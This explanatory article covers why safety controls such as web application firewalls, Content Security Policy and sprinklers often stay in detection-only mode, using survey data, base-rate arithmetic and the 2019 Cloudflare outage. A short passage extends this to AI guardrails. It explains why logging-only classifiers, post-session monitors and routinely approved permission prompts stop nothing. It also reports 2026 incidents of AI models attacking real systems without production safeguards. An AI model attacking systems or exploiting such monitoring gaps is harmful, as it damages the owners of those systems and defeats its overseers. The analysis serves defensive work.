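# Safety controls that are deployed but never switched on

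## What it takes for a control to be on

A control is a technical measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Virus scanners, fire sprinklers, hospital monitor alarms and the filters around AI models are all controls. Organisations keep inventories of the controls they own, partly because a list is easy to check. But a listed control can stop nothing. It may record attacks without blocking them, still have the weak settings it came with, run on only some of an organisation's servers, or raise alarms that nobody answers.

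Under common definitions, a safeguard can count as a control without being switched on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, collects several definitions in its glossary entry *security control*, and most of them describe safeguards "prescribed" for a system. An organisation can prescribe a safeguard, and pay for it, without ever switching it on. The *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), from the FAIR Institute, which promotes the measurement of risk in numbers, instead defines a control by its effect, as "anything that can be used to reduce the frequency or magnitude of loss". This includes laws, policies and people as well as technology. Because the definition requires only that a measure can be used to reduce loss, it also covers measures that are switched off.

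### Preventing and detecting

Preventive controls, such as locks, keep a harmful event from happening, while detective controls, such as burglar alarms, find one that has happened or is under way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies, makes the same distinction in *AS 2201* (2007) and adds that effective financial control often combines the two.

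Many security products have a setting that determines whether they enforce their rules or only detect violations. For example, a web application firewall (WAF) inspects the requests coming into a website. In enforcing mode, it blocks or changes the requests it flags as harmful. In detection-only mode, it flags the same requests in a log but lets every request through. Vendors also call detection-only mode monitor, log, count, audit or report-only mode.

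Detection-only mode is useful as a stage in deployment, but it becomes a problem when that stage never ends. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) covers products that watch networks or computers for signs of attack. Some have a "learning or simulation mode" that blocks nothing but records what the product would have blocked, so administrators can tune it before they risk cutting off harmless traffic. NIST advises organisations deploying these products on a live network to start with a few sensors and keep their blocking disabled at first.

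Sometimes detection is the best option available. *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (Akaichi and Kirrane, 2022), a survey of ways to restrict what people do with data they have received, separates rules that a data owner can make the recipient obey from rules whose violation the owner can only observe. It gives deletion as an example. A system can log that somebody ran the delete command, but it is hard to see whether the data are really gone, so a rule like that may have no enforcing mode to switch on.

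Detection, unlike prevention, can't work on its own. In the FAIR Institute's Boolean terms, prevention needs only one success, which can be keeping the attacker away, *or* deterring the attacker, *or* resisting the attack. Detection needs evidence to exist, *and* someone or something to review it, *and* the ability to tell harmful activity from normal activity, and it still needs a response afterwards. Moving a filter from enforcing to detection-only mode therefore makes its whole benefit depend on work that somebody has to do later.

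### From purchase to protection

Suppose a company buys a WAF for its websites. Five things have to be true before the purchase protects anyone:

1. Someone has installed it.
2. It lies in the path of the activity, so that requests pass through it on their way to a site.
3. It covers every instance. An instance is one running copy of a system, such as a server, a cloud account or an app.
4. It recognises the harm.
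5. It blocks the harm, or it raises an alarm that someone acts on in time.

In practice, a control can meet some of these conditions but not others, and sometimes this varies within a single product. IBM's *About the block response* lists three modes for the company's network intrusion prevention appliances. In "inline protection" the appliance drops attacking traffic. In "inline simulation" it only monitors traffic and generates alerts. In "passive monitoring" it can interrupt only one common type of connection. An appliance in simulation mode is installed and in the path of traffic, and it may recognise an attack, but it doesn't block it.

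Coverage is the share of relevant activity that passes through a control, and it depends heavily on which activity one counts as relevant. A camera on one entrance gives complete visibility of that entrance, as the FAIR Institute points out, but if the building has four entrances, coverage of the building is 25%. Similarly, if a company logs activity on only one web application, the team that runs it can truthfully report 100% coverage, while the company as a whole may have almost none.

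Coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. Drift occurs when instances that were meant to have the same settings become increasingly different, or when a setting moves away from its written policy. The FAIR Institute calls a departure from a control's intended state "variance" and traces most variance to changes such as a new software release, a new network connection or a staff member leaving. The person making the change did not know what the policy required, could not comply with it, or chose not to.

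How well a control recognizes attacks depends on its configuration as much as on the quality of the product. A default setting is the value a product has until somebody changes it, and an opt-in control is one that is off by default. NIST warned that, without considerable configuration, some intrusion detection systems may catch only a small number of older, easily identified attacks. That warning is nearly two decades old and the products have changed since, but a default still has to suit every customer, so it may not suit any of them well.

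It can be hard to tell whether a control is in enforcing mode, and an administrator who checks only one setting can get it wrong. Trend Micro's *About Intrusion Prevention*, the manual for an intrusion prevention product, describes one setting for the whole policy and another for each rule within it. If the policy is in Detect mode, every rule only detects, whatever its own setting. If the policy is in Prevent mode, individual rules can still be in Detect mode, and Trend Micro ships some of them that way. These include rules for mail programs, which block all mail downloads when in Prevent mode.

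A control must also work in time to limit the loss. The FAIR Institute describes each kind of loss as having a velocity, the time it takes to get from the start of the event to the greatest damage. How often reviews need to happen depends on this velocity. Reviews every few days do little against a loss that unfolds in hours, even if the log is complete and the reviewer is excellent. Reviewers who face a stream of alarms that need no action also respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue.

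### What an inventory records

An inventory usually records little more than whether a control is installed. In *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls*, the FAIR Institute argues that compliance frameworks generally have the same limitation, because they check whether a control is present when the useful question is how well it currently works.

The institute has a rival method to promote, and its complaint is unfair to some of the official guidance. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* has assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". NIST also introduced the 2021 draft of its assessment manual, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, with a warning that assessments are not about checklists. Still, a firewall in detection-only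 mode could meet two of NIST's three criteria. It is installed correctly, and if the owner intended a trial, it is operating as intended. It would fail only the third, because it doesn't block attacks.

In auditing, the PCAOB distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. A control has a deficiency in design if it would miss its objective even when operating exactly as designed, and a deficiency in operation if it is well designed but does not operate that way. A firewall that is meant to block attacks but is configured only to log them has a deficiency in design. If the person on duty ignores an alarm, that is a deficiency in operation. Checking that the software is installed and running finds neither problem. Asking the staff is not enough either, because the PCAOB ranks inquiry as the weakest kind of evidence and does not accept it alone as proof that a control works.

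### The share of harm that a control stops

The conditions combine into a product:

*share of harm stopped = coverage × detection rate × [share enforcing + (share detection-only × share of alarms acted on in time)]*

Coverage here includes the first three conditions, because a control has no effect on activity that bypasses it, whether it isn't installed, sits outside the path or misses a forgotten server. The detection rate is the share of the harm passing through the control that it detects. The bracket splits the detected harm by mode. In enforcing mode the control stops the harm itself, while in detection-only mode the harm stops only if someone acts on the alarm soon enough.

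A hypothetical control has 90% coverage and an 80% detection rate. Of its instances, 60% are in enforcing mode and 40% are in detection-only mode, and staff act in time on 10% of the alarms. If the organisation faces 1,000 harmful events, 100 fall outside the control's coverage. The control detects 720 of the other 900, blocks 432 of those and raises alarms about the remaining 288, of which staff stop about 29. Together, the control and staff stop about 461 events, or 46%, although the inventory lists the control's coverage as 90%.

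The largest single loss in this example is not the uncovered tenth, nor the attacks that the control failed to recognise. It is the 259 events that the control recognised correctly and let through. Changing one number at a time shows where the protection lies:

| Change to the example | Share of harm stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Coverage rises from 90% to 100% | 51% |
| Detection rate rises from 80% to 90% | 52% |
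| Alarms acted on in time rise from 10% to 50% | 58% |
| Every instance is in enforcing mode | 72% |
| Every instance is in detection-only mode | 7% |

The inventory would show the same 90% in every row except the one where coverage rises. The inputs are illustrative, and a different organisation would get a different ranking. The formula also leaves out the harmless activity that a control blocks by mistake when it is enforced.

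This kind of multiplication has been used before. CRML's *Control effectiveness*, the documentation of a small open-source risk model, multiplies a control's effectiveness when it is running by its coverage and by whether it is running at all. The FAIR Institute rates controls on almost the same three attributes, which it calls capability, coverage and reliability. The bracket adds the case of a control that is running and working but set not to intervene.

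*NFPA sprinkler statistics* (Bieber) summarises estimates by the National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, of how well sprinklers worked from 2017 to 2021. Sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to trigger them and were effective in 97% of those, or 89% of all such fires. Of the systems that did not operate, 61% had been turned off, which is about 5% of all fires large enough to trigger sprinklers. Nobody recorded why they were off. Fire crews, not sprinkler specialists, collected the data, so the causes of failure are less certain than the totals.

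The American estimates exclude fires that broke out in parts of a building without sprinklers, so they measure every link except coverage, which can matter a great deal. The *Optimal Sprinkler Report* (2019) looked at fires in England in buildings where a sprinkler system was present but did not operate. Of the 879 fires with a recorded reason, 370 were in an area that the system did not cover, and only 18 involved a system that somebody had turned off. The two sets of figures don't really conflict, since they count different fires, but the 89% alone doesn't show how often a fire starts in an area without sprinklers.

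### When the factors are not independent

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, meaning that harm is no more likely to arrive where the control is missing than where it is present, and that the control recognises harm equally well in either mode. This assumption may be tolerable for fires, but attackers break it because they look for gaps. If half of all harmful attempts go to the uncovered tenth of the organisation in the example, effective coverage is 50% and the share of harm stopped falls to about 26%, even though the inventory is unchanged. Attackers may also target the control itself. NIST notes that they often attack intrusion detection systems, and that a compromised system can be useless for detecting later attacks. In auditing, the PCAOB similarly holds that controls are usually more likely to fail against fraud than against honest error.

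Dependence can arise without an adversary. The rules that an administrator leaves in detection-only mode are unlikely to be a random sample, since they tend to be the ones that would disrupt ordinary work, like Trend Micro's mail rules. Controls can also degrade together. *Control Physiology*, a 2026 paper, simulated a ransomware attack on a hospital 1,000 times and found that the controls' efficacy differed by about 17% from the value given by the FAIR Institute's formula. The gap arose because outside changes degraded several controls at once, and it disappeared when each control drifted by itself. No hospital has confirmed this result, but the mechanism is plausible. Dependence can also help, since an organisation that enforces first on its most exposed systems will do better than the product suggests. Against an attacker looking for the weak spot, 46% is more likely to be too high than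 too low.

### The same conditions in AI

The controls that developers place around an AI model, called guardrails, have to meet the same conditions. A classifier is a model that labels an input, an output or an action, for example as dangerous or safe. It is in enforcing mode if the label "dangerous" stops the answer, and in detection-only mode if the label is only logged. A monitor that reads transcripts after a session has ended cannot block anything in that session, however accurate it is, so it helps only if someone acts on its reports before the damage is done or repeated. Agents are AI models that take actions through tools such as a browser or a command line. The software that gives an agent its tools, called the harness, stops before a risky action and asks the user to approve it. This permission prompt blocks the action only until the user approves it, so a user who approves everything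 gets no more protection from it than from a log. The same model may also have different guardrails in a consumer app, behind a developer interface and in the laboratory's own tests. In the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked real systems, the models were running without the safeguards that the companies use on released products.

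## How often web defenses stay in detection-only mode

In the example above, the largest loss came from attacks that the control recognised and let through. The size of that loss in practice depends on how many organisations leave their controls in detection-only mode. For WAFs, the main evidence is a handful of surveys that security vendors paid for. In one from 2019, 43% of organisations used their WAFs only to generate alerts. For Content Security Policy, another web control, anyone can check a site's mode from outside. In 2026, only about 7% of sites with a policy used report-only mode alone. But in a study covering seven years, just over half of the sites that tried report-only mode never went on to enforce any policy.

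### How a WAF handles a request

A traditional firewall decides whether to let traffic through from simple facts such as the sender's address. A WAF reads the request itself. Products differ, but a common design works like this:

1. The WAF splits the request into parts, such as the page address, the cookies and the contents of each form field.
2. It compares each part with a set of rules. A rule describes a pattern that is common in attacks and rare in ordinary use.
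3. Every rule that matches adds points to a score, and rules for more dangerous patterns add more points.
4. The WAF compares the score with a threshold.
5. If the score reaches the threshold, the WAF logs the request. In enforcing mode it also refuses the request, and the visitor sees an error page.

Suppose a web application firewall (WAF) has an attack threshold of 5 points. A customer enters a surname with an apostrophe, which matches one rule and scores 2, so the request goes through in either blocking or detection-only mode. Another request matches three rules and scores 12. Both modes record it as an attack, but only blocking mode stops it. A monthly count of detected attacks would therefore look much the same whether the WAF had stopped all of them or none.

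If an administrator raised the threshold to 50 to stop customer complaints, the WAF would let the second request through even in enforcing mode.

### Where the switch sits

In some products, the setting that makes the WAF block traffic is separate from the one that turns it on. NGINX's *Set Up App Security Monitor Mode*, a manual page for its Controller software, describes two settings, "isEnabled" and "isMonitorOnly". When both are true, the WAF generates security events and collects metrics but rejects no traffic. Administrators change these settings in an application component's configuration, so a company with many applications has many places to check.

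The equivalent setting is DetectionOnly in ModSecurity, an open-source WAF, Detection mode in Microsoft's Azure, and Count in Amazon Web Services.

A buyer who compares products by their test results may not notice that some start in detection-only mode. For its *Cloud WAAP Imperva CyberRisk Report* (2024), SecureIQLab tested cloud products that protect web applications. It kept the default configuration of most products, but changed any default setting that only detected attacks to blocking. This is a sensible way to compare how well products recognise attacks, but a customer who keeps a detection-only default gets none of the blocking that the test measured.

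### What WAF owners report

For *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, Ponemon (2019) surveyed 595 IT and security staff responsible for their organisation's web application firewall (WAF). Cequence Security, which sells application security products, sponsored the work. Jones, Cequence's marketing chief, wrote in *Most Organizations Are Dissatisfied with Their Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* that 43% of organisations used their WAFs only to generate alerts, not to block attacks.

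The rest of the result is unclear. Data Center Knowledge's *Web Application Firewalls Aren’t Doing the Job, Survey Finds* reports that 43% relied on WAFs to generate alerts, 35% used them for "detection and blocking", and 22% used them for "both functions". These add up to 100%, so they look like three answers to one question, but "detection and blocking" already covers both functions. Ponemon reports only the 22% figure, as the share of WAFs that both detect and block attacks, and states in the heading that most WAFs only detect them.

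There are two ways to make sense of this:

| Meaning of the 35% | Only detect | Block attacks |
|---|---|---|
| They block attacks without generating alerts | 43% | 57% |
| They detect attacks in some way but do not block them | 78% | 22% |

The first reading is probably right. It makes for a more natural question, with "alerts", "blocking" and "both" as the possible answers, and it agrees better with the account in Data Center Knowledge. The second reading does fit Ponemon's heading, since 43% is not "most". If the other numbers in the earlier example stay the same, the control and staff together stop about 44% of harmful events under the first reading and about 21% under the second.

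A detection-only WAF might still protect a site if staff dealt with its alerts quickly. In the same survey, staff spent an average of 45 hours a week responding to alerts, while their organisations protected an average of 158 web, mobile and other applications. That is about 17 minutes per application per week. Applications differ widely in how many alerts they produce, so the time spent on each will vary, but an average this low leaves staff little time to catch attacks as they happen.

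The survey also found that 65% of respondents saw attacks bypass their WAF frequently or sometimes. A detection-only WAF lets through even the attacks it recognises, and respondents could reasonably have described those as bypasses. Some of the dissatisfaction with the products may therefore be with how their owners had configured them.

An older survey has a similar problem with its headline. Ponemon Institute's *The Cost of Web Application Attacks* (2015), which Akamai sponsored, asked 594 people in the United States where their WAF sat. An in-line WAF lies in the path of the traffic and can block it. An out-of-line WAF receives only a copy. The answers were:

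| Position of the WAF | All respondents | Respondents with a WAF |
|---|---|---|
| In-line only | 20% | 29% |
| Out-of-line only | 23% | 34% |
| Some in-line, some out-of-line | 25% | 37% |
| No WAF | 30% | – |
| Unsure | 2% | – |

The 20% is a share of all respondents, including those without a WAF. The report wrongly describes it as a share of the organisations that have one, and concludes that most organisations have not deployed theirs in a way that lets them stop attacks. The second column of percentages excludes respondents without a WAF. About two thirds of the organisations with a WAF had at least some of it in-line, where it could block attacks. That figure is an upper limit on the share that were blocking attacks, because the survey did not ask how many of the in-line WAFs were in enforcing mode.

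The respondents may not have known their own systems well. When asked which WAF position was most effective at stopping known malware, 40% chose out-of-line and 27% chose in-line, although an out-of-line WAF cannot stop anything by itself. The survey's response rate was 3.4% from 17,402 invitations, and Ponemon Institute warned that people who did not reply might hold quite different views.

In the third survey, *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security*, Grady and DeMattia (2021) asked about behaviour more directly. They surveyed 500 IT, security and software development staff in March 2021 on behalf of Fastly, another vendor. Respondents said what their organisations had done in the past 12 months because of false positives from their web security tools: 53% had moved tools from blocking to log or monitor mode, 12% had turned tools off, 26% had done both, and 9% had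 done neither. In total, 79% had moved at least one tool to detection-only mode within a year, and 38% had turned at least one off.

These figures do not mean that 79% of WAFs were in detection-only mode. The organisations had an average of 11 web security tools each, and one that moved a single tool counts the same as one that moved them all. Respondents were also not asked whether anyone had later moved the tools back. Grady and DeMattia add that 82% of respondents' organisations turned tools off less than a month after deploying them. This is hard to reconcile with the 38% that had turned anything off in the past year, unless the 82% refers only to that group.

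The surveys support the claims that detection-only mode is common and that organisations often return to it after trying blocking. A WAF can therefore leave enforcing mode long after its initial trial has ended. The exact share in detection-only mode is much less certain, because all three sponsors had products to sell to dissatisfied customers and all three surveys relied on what people said about their own employers.

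None of the surveys measured how long a WAF had been in detection-only mode, so their results don't distinguish a WAF in the second week of a careful trial from one forgotten five years ago. Outside researchers can't easily collect this data themselves, because visitors to a site can't see which mode its WAF is in. To find out, researchers would have to send the site something that looks like an attack and see whether it gets through.

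### A control with a public mode

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of instructions that a website sends to the browser along with a page. Its original purpose was to limit the damage when an attacker inserts a script into the page. The policy lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images and other content. The browser does not run scripts from sources that are not on the list.

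The site sends the instructions in a header, a line of text that accompanies the page but that visitors don't normally see. To test a policy before enforcing it, a site can send it in a different header, Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only. The browser then runs everything as usual and, if the site has given an address for reports, sends details of what the policy would have blocked. A site can send both headers at once, for example to enforce an existing policy while it tests a stricter one.

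A researcher can tell which mode a policy is in by requesting the page, because each mode has its own header. The Internet Archive has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and also keeps the headers, so researchers can see which modes sites used over many years without relying on anyone's memory.

*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used a web archive to trace the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. It took one saved copy of each site per day and, on days without one, carried the last known policy forward. To check the archive, it compared 38,129 of the copies with those in a second archive, and the policies differed in only 1.9% of cases.

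During those seven years, 449 of the 10,000 sites tried a report-only policy that restricted content such as scripts. Their later behaviour was as follows:

| After trying report-only mode for content | Sites | Share of the 449 |
|---|---|---|
| Never enforced any policy | 233 | 52% |
| Enforced a policy, but only for other purposes | 86 | 19% |
| Enforced a policy that restricted content | 130 | 29% |

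The paper's introduction gives the number of sites that never enforced a policy as 251, or 56%, but its results section gives 233. The second figure is more likely to be right, because those 233 sites and the 216 that did enforce a policy add up to 449, the total that tried report-only mode. By either count, more than half of these sites never enforced anything, and fewer than a third enforced the kind of policy they had been testing.

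Some of the 52% may have had little time to start enforcing a policy. A site that began its trial in late 2018 would count as never having enforced one, even if it did so in early 2019. Other sites may have learned from the reports that enforcement would break their pages and given up. Roth and colleagues describe this as a way to fail gracefully, since no visitor saw a broken page. The trial worked as intended in those cases, but the site remained without the protection.

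Sites that kept trying to enforce a policy often needed years. Airbnb first sent a report-only policy in November 2014, with 17 approved sources of scripts. By the following March the list had grown to 21, and a day later Airbnb changed the policy to accept scripts from any site with an encrypted connection. In May 2015 it enforced a policy for about a week, switched it off, and restored it two weeks later. Over the next two and a half years it made 222 changes to the policy, which still accepted scripts from any encrypted site. Airbnb did not settle on an enforced policy with a limited list of sources until March 2018.

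Roth and colleagues counted 29 attempts by ResearchGate, a network for scientists, to enforce a working policy before the site moved back to report-only mode in September 2018. It dropped the policy ten weeks later. Someone who checked the site only once, in October, would have found it in report-only mode and could easily have thought it was preparing to enforce.

### How many sites are in report-only mode now

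Two large scans from 2026 found few sites in report-only mode. In August, CentralCSP's *State of the Web 2026* covered 521,442 domains, of which 114,974, or 22.0%, had a Content Security Policy (CSP). Of those, 90.8% only enforced their policies, 2.6% used both modes, and 6.6% used report-only mode alone. The 22.0% adoption rate is close to the 21.9% in *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, which analyses a different set of sites. The 2024 edition put adoption at 18.5%.

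The other scan, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Of the 819,002 popular sites that responded, 170,057 sent an enforced policy and 9,979 sent a report-only one. Some sites may have sent both, so at most 5.5% of the sites with a policy relied on report-only mode alone. In Helme's first crawl, in August 2015, the corresponding maximum was 13%, though only about 1,600 sites had a policy of either kind. Helme runs a service that collects CSP reports, but that gives him no obvious reason to undercount sites in report-only mode.

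These low figures are compatible with the 52% from the archive study because they count different things. Report-only mode is rare overall. Roth and colleagues found that it was much less popular than enforcement, and concluded that most developers were enforcing policies without first testing them on their visitors. But of the 10,558 domains in CentralCSP's scan that used report-only mode in some form, 72% enforced no policy.

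Many more than 7% of WAFs probably start in detection-only mode, because a WAF can block paying customers and NIST advises organisations to start similar products with blocking disabled. CSP's low share is not typical even of controls whose mode is public. In Helme's crawl, 51.4% of the domains with a DMARC policy, which tells mail servers how to treat forged email, had it in monitor-only mode.

### Enforced policies that block little

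A policy can be in enforcing mode and still allow almost everything. Many policies contain an exception called "unsafe-inline", which permits scripts written directly into the page. Sites add it because their own pages contain such scripts, and removing them can mean rewriting much of the site. But the browser then usually can't distinguish the site's own scripts from ones an attacker has inserted.

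By the end of 2018, 1,032 of the 10,000 sites in the archive study enforced a CSP. Only 421 of those policies tried to restrict scripts, and 378 of the 421 contained the exception without the safeguards that would have made browsers ignore it. The other 43 sites, or 0.4% of the sample, enforced a policy that restricted scripts and did not have this weakness, though some may have had others.

Of 373 sites that approved scripts by domain name, 50 had at some point listed a domain that somebody else could have abused, because the name had expired, contained a typo or pointed to a private network address. Domains can expire at any time, so a policy can become weaker without anyone editing it.

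More recently, HTTP Archive found "unsafe-inline" in 92% of policies that have a rule for scripts, while Helme found it in 46.8% of all policies and CentralCSP in 37.1%. The different denominators probably explain most of the gap, because many policies have no rule for scripts. In CentralCSP's scan, only 39.4% of the sites with a CSP had the main rule for scripts.

The 92% figure is somewhat too high as a measure of the problem, because modern browsers ignore the "unsafe-inline" exception in policies that use nonces. A nonce is a code that changes every time the page loads. The site marks its own scripts with it, and the browser runs only the inline scripts that carry it. About 20% of the policies with a rule for scripts used nonces. Even if all of those also contained "unsafe-inline", the exception may still be in effect in roughly 70% of policies. There is little sign of a large improvement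 since 2018.

CentralCSP graded policies on how cleanly they were written and how well they protected against attacks. They averaged 98 out of 100 for clean writing and 29 for protection, and 91.0% failed the security check. That failure rate is partly a result of strict grading, since a policy's worst problem determines its score. However, policies that never tried to restrict scripts do not explain the result, because the main rule for scripts failed 89.4% of the time where sites used it.

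Many sites use CSP without a rule for scripts, either to force encrypted connections or to keep other sites from displaying their pages inside a frame, which can trick visitors into clicking on something they can't see. These rules are short and need little upkeep, and the one against framing passed 76.8% of the time in CentralCSP's scan. They don't protect against inserted scripts, but a list of sites that "enforce CSP" would not distinguish sites with only these rules from sites that also restrict scripts.

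Some sites send instructions for a control that no longer exists. The X-XSS-Protection header configured a browser filter against injected scripts. Browsers have since removed the filter, partly because it could create vulnerabilities. In June 2026, Helme found the header on 163,114 sites, up slightly from four years earlier.

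## Why the change to blocking is put off

An organisation that leaves a filter in detection-only mode may have a good reason. Attacks are so rare among ordinary requests that even an accurate filter flags many more harmless requests than attacks. If it were set to block, it would turn away everyone who sent those harmless requests. This also suggests that many organisations could start by blocking with their most precise rules. Incentives and badly planned trials probably explain much of the remaining delay.

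### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a website receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of all events that are harmful, is then 1 in 10,000. The site's WAF detects 95% of the attacks. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless requests, and these mistakes are false positives. In one day:

| | Attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 |
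| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,900 |

Precision is the share of a control's alarms that are correct. Here it is 95 out of about 1,095, or 8.7%. More than nine in ten flagged requests are harmless, even though the WAF classifies 99.9% of harmless requests correctly.

Most people find this surprising because they overlook the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

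Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and flagged one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. In the tests he reviewed, several detectors raised false alarms at 10 to 1,000 times the rate he thought acceptable, though the best came close to that rate. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic applies to any control meant to detect something rare.

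On the website too, reducing false positives would improve the WAF's precision more than catching more attacks would. If the WAF caught all 100 attacks, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If it instead produced a tenth as many false positives, its precision would rise to 49%.

### What a missed attack has to cost

Axelsson was mainly concerned with the people who have to answer alarms. In enforcing mode the WAF acts without them, but each false positive becomes a blocked visitor. Whether that is worth it depends on the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. Blocking pays if

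*95 × cost of a missed attack > 1,000 × cost of a wrongly blocked request*

Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 10.5 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. For any filter, the required ratio is (1 − precision) ÷ precision. This assumes that nobody would otherwise act on the filter's log. If staff already stop a tenth of the detected attacks, blocking adds less and the required ratio rises to 11.7.

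A ratio of 10.5 can be hard to reach even though a breach can cost millions, because the relevant cost is an average over all missed attacks. Most attacks on a website fail even if nothing blocks them, often because they target software that the site doesn't use.

For example, suppose that one missed attack in 100,000 leads to a breach costing $10 million, so that a missed attack costs $100 on average. If a wrongly blocked request costs $5 in lost profit, the ratio is 20 and blocking saves money. If only one missed attack in a million leads to a breach, the ratio is 2 and blocking loses money. The attacks that the WAF recognised but let through would cause a breach about every three years in the first case and about every 29 years in the second. After two years without a breach, the company could not tell which case it was in. It can estimate the cost of a wrongly blocked request from its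 sales records, but it has to guess the average cost of a missed attack.

The required ratio also changes with the number of attacks. On a day with 10,000 attacks instead of 100, the same WAF would have a precision of 91%, and blocking would be worthwhile even if a missed attack did only a fifth as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. A trial during a quiet month can therefore make a filter look less useful than it would be on a day with many attacks.

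### Starting with the most precise rules

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Products with a separate mode for each rule, like Trend Micro's, let operators avoid this dilemma by turning on blocking for only some rules.

Suppose that a few of the website's rules are very precise, and that they account for 60 of the 95 detected attacks but only 20 of the 1,000 false positives:

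| Rules | Attacks detected | False positives | Precision | Blocking pays if a missed attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | 60 | 20 | 75% | 0.33 times a wrongly blocked request |
| Other rules | 35 | 980 | 3.4% | 28 times |
| All rules | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 10.5 times |

If a missed attack is five times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request, enforcing all the rules does more harm than good, but enforcing only the precise ones is clearly worthwhile. At 15 times, enforcing all the rules does more good than harm, but enforcing only the precise ones yields about twice the net benefit. The other rules are worth enforcing only if a missed attack is more than 28 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request.

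An organisation that makes one decision for all of a filter's rules may correctly conclude that blocking every flagged request would stop too many harmless ones, but wrongly leave blocking off for the precise rules too. The split in the table is hypothetical, and a real filter may have few rules as precise as these. To find them, someone has to review the flagged requests and work out which were harmless.

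### Who pays for a mistake

The cost rule treats the organisation as one decision-maker, but the person who changes the setting faces different consequences from the organisation. If blocking breaks the payment page, customers complain within minutes and the change log shows who did it. If the WAF stays in detection-only mode and an attack succeeds, the organisation may not find out for months. By then many people share the responsibility, including whoever wrote the vulnerable software and whoever failed to update it.

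Suppose the web team bears the full cost of wrongly blocked requests but only a quarter of the cost of a breach, because the rest falls on customers, insurers and other departments. Blocking is then worthwhile for the team only if a missed attack costs at least 42 times as much as a wrongly blocked request, instead of 10.5 times. If there is also an even chance that the breach is discovered after the team's manager has changed jobs, the ratio must reach 84 for blocking to be worthwhile for the manager. If the true ratio is 20, leaving blocking off would be rational for the manager but would harm the organisation.

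It is uncertain how much avoiding blame matters in practice. In Grady and DeMattia's survey, most organisations had recently taken a tool out of blocking mode because of false positives. This could be because staff were avoiding blame or because the false positives did more harm than the attacks.

An organisation can reduce the imbalance by requiring a named manager to accept in writing the risk of a breach when it decides not to block. That manager is then on record for the decision, just as whoever caused an outage is on record in the change log.

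### How a trial becomes permanent

Most organisations that start in detection-only mode presumably intend to switch to blocking later. They may be more likely to do so if the trial has an owner, an end date and a set standard that its results must meet before blocking starts.

Without an exit test, staff tend to wait until the false positives stop. They may never stop, because the website keeps changing and each new page or form can trigger a rule. A usable test sets a number, such as no harmless requests flagged in three million. If a rule passes, there is 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below one in a million, which on this website means at most about one wrongly blocked request a day. The site receives three million requests in three days, but a sensible trial runs long enough to cover month-end invoices and any annual sale before it ends, because these can produce new kinds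 of requests.

The owner's main job is to sort the true alarms from the false ones. If nobody does that, the log grows but the precision of each rule remains unknown, and after a year the organisation is no better able to decide whether to start blocking than it was after a week.

Without an end date, staff in effect decide every day whether to wait one more, and waiting looks harmless because on almost any given day nothing happens. In the example with a ratio of 20, however, each day of delay costs $4,500 on average, even after subtracting the cost of wrongly blocked requests, which adds up to an expected loss of about $1.6 million over a year. An end date helps only if it triggers some action, for instance if the WAF starts blocking on that date unless someone signs an extension.

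These safeguards would not make every trial succeed, because some websites are hard to protect without breaking them. ResearchGate repeatedly tried to enforce its Content Security Policy before giving up, so someone there was evidently trying to complete the change.

### An outage caused in detection-only mode

Cloudflare, which filters and relays traffic for many websites, first runs new web application firewall rules in detection-only mode to measure how often they are wrong. On July 2, 2019, it released a rule in this mode, and the rule brought down much of its service worldwide.

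Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traces the outage to a badly written search pattern. As the text got longer, the software tried more and more ways of fitting the pattern to it. A simplified version took 23 steps to check three characters and 555 to check 22. Running the rule in detection-only mode did not prevent the outage, because a web application firewall (WAF) has to evaluate a rule before it can log the result. Cloudflare's processors around the world reached nearly 100% load, and visitors saw error pages. In its first notice, Cloudflare reported that traffic fell by 82% at the worst point.

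The events unfolded quickly (times are in UTC):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:42 | An engineer releases the rule |
| 13:45 | The first alert reaches staff |
| 14:00 | Staff identify the WAF as the cause |
| 14:07 | They switch off the WAF worldwide |
| 14:09 | Traffic returns to normal |
| 14:52 | They switch the WAF back on |

A rule that was only supposed to log left customers for 45 minutes without any WAF rules, including the ones that blocked attacks. Cloudflare's other protections kept running.

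Cloudflare released most of its software in stages, first to a location that only its employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to everyone. Web application firewall rules skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. Weeks before an outage, engineers accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive processor use. Cloudflare restored it afterward and introduced staged releases for rules, except in emergencies.

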